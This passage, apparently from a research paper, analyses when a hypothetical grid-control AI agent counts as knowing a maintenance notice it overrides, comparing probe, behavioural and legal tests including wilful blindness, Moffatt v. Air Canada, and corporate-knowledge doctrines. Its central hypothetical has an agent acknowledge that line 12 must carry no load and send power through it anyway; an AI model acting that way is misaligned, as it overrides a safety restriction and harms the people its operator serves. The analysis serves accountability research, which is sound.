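- **Wilful blindness.** The person believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.
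- **Recklessness.** The person knew of a substantial and unjustified risk.
- **Negligence.** The person should have known of such a risk but didn't.

In that case, a manufacturer called Pentalpha copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that the evidence was enough to show wilful blindness, which the law treats like actual knowledge. But it rejected the lower court's broader view that deliberately disregarding a known risk is a form of actual knowledge. The Supreme Court of Canada similarly held in *R. v. Briscoe (M.E.) et al* (2010) that wilful blindness can stand in for knowledge when someone becomes suspicious enough to see the need for further inquiries and deliberately chooses not to make them.

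A human employee in the grid agent's place who never retrieved the notice, or who had it but didn't take it in, would probably be negligent at most. An employee who wrote down the restriction would have actual knowledge of it, though not necessarily of the outage that would follow.

An employee who dismissed the notice as fake could fall into any of the other three categories. Someone who thought it was fake but could easily have checked the maintenance log was negligent. Someone who saw a serious chance that it was real was reckless. The employee was wilfully blind only if they believed the notice was probably real and avoided the log so as not to find out.

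These categories are hard to apply to a model because most depend on what someone believed, which is the point in dispute. But a court can often avoid the problem by asking whether the company took reasonable care.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot answer that contradicted the page it linked to. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It linked to a page on the same website stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

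Moffatt bought tickets and applied within the 90 days. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund, arguing that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal didn't need to decide what the chatbot knew to make this finding.

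Brink and colleagues use this case to introduce false answers from language models, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The chatbot may have been a language model with the linked page in its context window, a language model without that page, or a program that returned prewritten answers. The case therefore shows how one tribunal assigned responsibility for a wrong answer, but it isn't a known example of a model overriding a document.

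### Where the tests disagree

The table shows whether the agent knew, or at least believed, that line 12 must carry no load. The last row treats the agent as a human employee.

| Test | Never retrieved | Encoded but not mentioned | Acknowledged and overridden | Dismissed as fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if reading the notice's content is enough |
| Behaviour | No | No | No, unless its other actions show belief | No |
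| Consistency | No | Depends on its other answers | Only if the command doesn't count as a contradiction | No |
| Acknowledgement | No | No | Yes | No |
| Extended mind | Yes, if it normally finds and follows such notices | No | No | No |
| Law | No, but possibly negligent | No, but probably negligent | Yes | No, unless wilfully blind |

When the agent never retrieved the notice, it can count as knowing what the notice said only under the extended-mind test. That test is based on what the agent can normally use, while the others are based on what it had or did on this occasion.

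The disagreement over the notice that the agent *encoded but did not mention* reflects an old split in philosophy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes representationalist views, which focus on a believer's internal representations, from dispositionalist views, which define belief by how it corresponds to behaviour. These suit a probe and the behavioural test, respectively. AI researchers once leaned towards the representationalist view. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) describes the standard view at the time, in which a machine knew a fact if its state encoded it as a sentence or if it followed logically from other encoded sentences. By that view, an agent that encoded the notice and a few rules about power lines would know that an outage was coming even if it never worked this out.

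The behavioural test, by contrast, is too strict. Overriding a fact means not acting on it, so if Google DeepMind used this test instead of its probe criterion, overridden facts would almost never count as known. The harm would nearly always count as a mistake, even when the agent had written down the danger first.

The agent that *acknowledged and overrode* the notice is the clearest case of knowledge, although the behavioural and extended-mind tests still tend to suggest that it didn't know. The example with *z* shows that its action doesn't have to contradict its written statement, since an agent can believe a notice but not strongly enough to act on it. The agent may also have stopped relying on what it wrote by the time it acted, in which case it knew at one step and not at the next. Its other actions and the contents of its context window would help distinguish these explanations.

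Most of the tests show that the agent that dismissed the notice as fake knew what the notice claimed but didn't believe it. Only the probe result is unclear, because finding "line 12, no load" in the activations doesn't show whether the network treats it as true. Researchers could train a second probe on notices that the model accepts and rejects, but that probe would test for belief rather than for the notice's content.

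### Whether the store, the retriever or the model knew

In a RAG system, the store, the retriever and the model are often separate programs, so the notice can reach one without reaching the next. Even if it reaches the model, only one copy of the model has it.

In *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, Chopra (2012) quotes an account of Tibetan monks who memorise their texts because knowing where information is stored is not enough. By that standard, an agent doesn't know the contents of a notice just because the notice is in its store. But the operator that owns the store may still be responsible for what it contains. Chopra and White (2005) had already separated these questions in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, asking both when an artificial agent knows something and when that knowledge also counts as that of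 its principal, the person or company it acts for.

Commercial law has rules for a similar problem within companies. The New York State Senate's *Notice; Knowledge* (2014), a section of the state's commercial code, defines "knowledge" as actual knowledge but allows a person to have "notice" of a fact without knowing it. A company can receive a notification when someone delivers it properly to its place of business, even if nobody reads it. The notification takes effect for a particular transaction when it reaches the person handling that transaction, or when it would have reached them if the company had used reasonable routines for passing on important information.

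The code was not written for AI agents, but by analogy the grid agent is the person handling the transaction, and the retriever is the company's routine for passing on information. If the retriever is set up well and usually delivers maintenance notices, one miss doesn't necessarily count against the operator. If nobody set it up to look for maintenance notices, the operator should be treated as if the notice had arrived. Once the notice is in the context window, retrieval has succeeded, and any remaining failure lies with the model or whoever deployed it.

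Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, describes two legal approaches to deciding what a company knows. The identification doctrine is based on what the people who direct the company know. The collective knowledge doctrine, in some forms, combines what different people in the company know. Under this doctrine, the operator might count as knowing both that line 12 was under maintenance and that power was about to flow through it, even if the maintenance team knew only the first fact and the agent knew only the second.

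Perrier proposes measuring a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably it could establish a fact. For a fact φ, the score is

$$S(\varphi) = \max_{\pi} \; \frac{1 - \varepsilon_\pi}{1 + T_\pi/\tau}$$

Here π is any procedure available to the company, *T* is its expected cost, such as the time it takes, and τ is a reference time that depends on the situation. The total error rate, ε, combines errors in retrieving, generating and checking the answer:

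$$1 - \varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon_{\text{ret}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{gen}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{ver}})$$

The company counts as knowing the fact if its score reaches a threshold that depends on the legal standard and the stakes.

Suppose a search for the notice takes 2 seconds, the reference time is 60 seconds, and the error rates are 5% for retrieval and 2% for checking. If the model then gets the answer wrong 40% of the time because it overrides the notice, this procedure scores 0.54. An employee who reads the search results directly avoids the generation error, and if that takes about the same time, the score is 0.90. The company's score is the higher of the two, so with a threshold of 0.8, the company knew about the maintenance no matter how often its model ignored the notice.

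This test seems right for deciding who should pay for the outage, because an operator shouldn't escape responsibility by using a model that ignores its records. It is a poor test of what the agent knew, because the score would be the same even if the agent had never run. It measures what the company could have found out, which is closer to "should have known" than to actual knowledge.

Perrier also suggests that a company's decision not to run an easy search could support a finding of wilful blindness. Under the rule in *Global-Tech*, the company must also have believed that the search would probably reveal the fact. A company that never thought to check would be negligent instead.

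"The model" can refer to the underlying model, one run of it with a particular context, or a persona it has adopted, and Smolin and Wilder ask which of these a belief belongs to. They let models reason for a while, split each run into separate copies, and compared the copies' beliefs. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the models reasoned, so it can make sense to attribute a belief to one run rather than to the underlying model.

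That is clearly the case for line 12, because another copy of the same model serving a different operator would have no information about the notice. Even within a single run, the notice can drop out of the context window between the search and the command, as the emails did in *SEAM*. To find out what information the agent had when it gave the command, an investigator would need a record of its context window at that moment.
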